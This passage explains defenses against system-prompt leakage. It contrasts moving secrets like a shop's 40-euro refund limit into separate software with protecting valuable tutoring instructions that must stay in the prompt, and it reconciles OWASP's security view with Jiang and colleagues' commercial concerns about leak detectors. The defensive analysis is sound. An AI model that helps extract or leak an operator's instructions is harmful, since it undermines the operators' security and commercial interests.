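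The shop could follow this advice by moving the 40-euro limit into its refund software. The chatbot would submit each request, and the software would either approve it or send it to the duty manager. The chatbot could not disclose the limit because it would never receive it. Customers could still estimate the limit by seeing which refunds were approved, but the software would enforce it whatever anyone persuaded the chatbot to say.

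This doesn't work for instructions that the model itself has to follow. A tutoring company may have spent months refining instructions for how its assistant should respond to a wrong answer, and no outside program can follow them for the model. Jiang and colleagues make this point about commercially valuable prompts in general, since removing the prompt also removes the behavior it was written to produce.

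The two positions are compatible, because OWASP is mainly concerned with security, while Jiang and colleagues are also concerned with commercial value. An operator can move passwords, permissions and fixed limits into other software, and use a detector to protect the instructions that remain. If the detector then missed a leak, the owner would lose some competitive advantage, but nobody could use the leak to break in. The operator could therefore accept more misses to spoil fewer answers.
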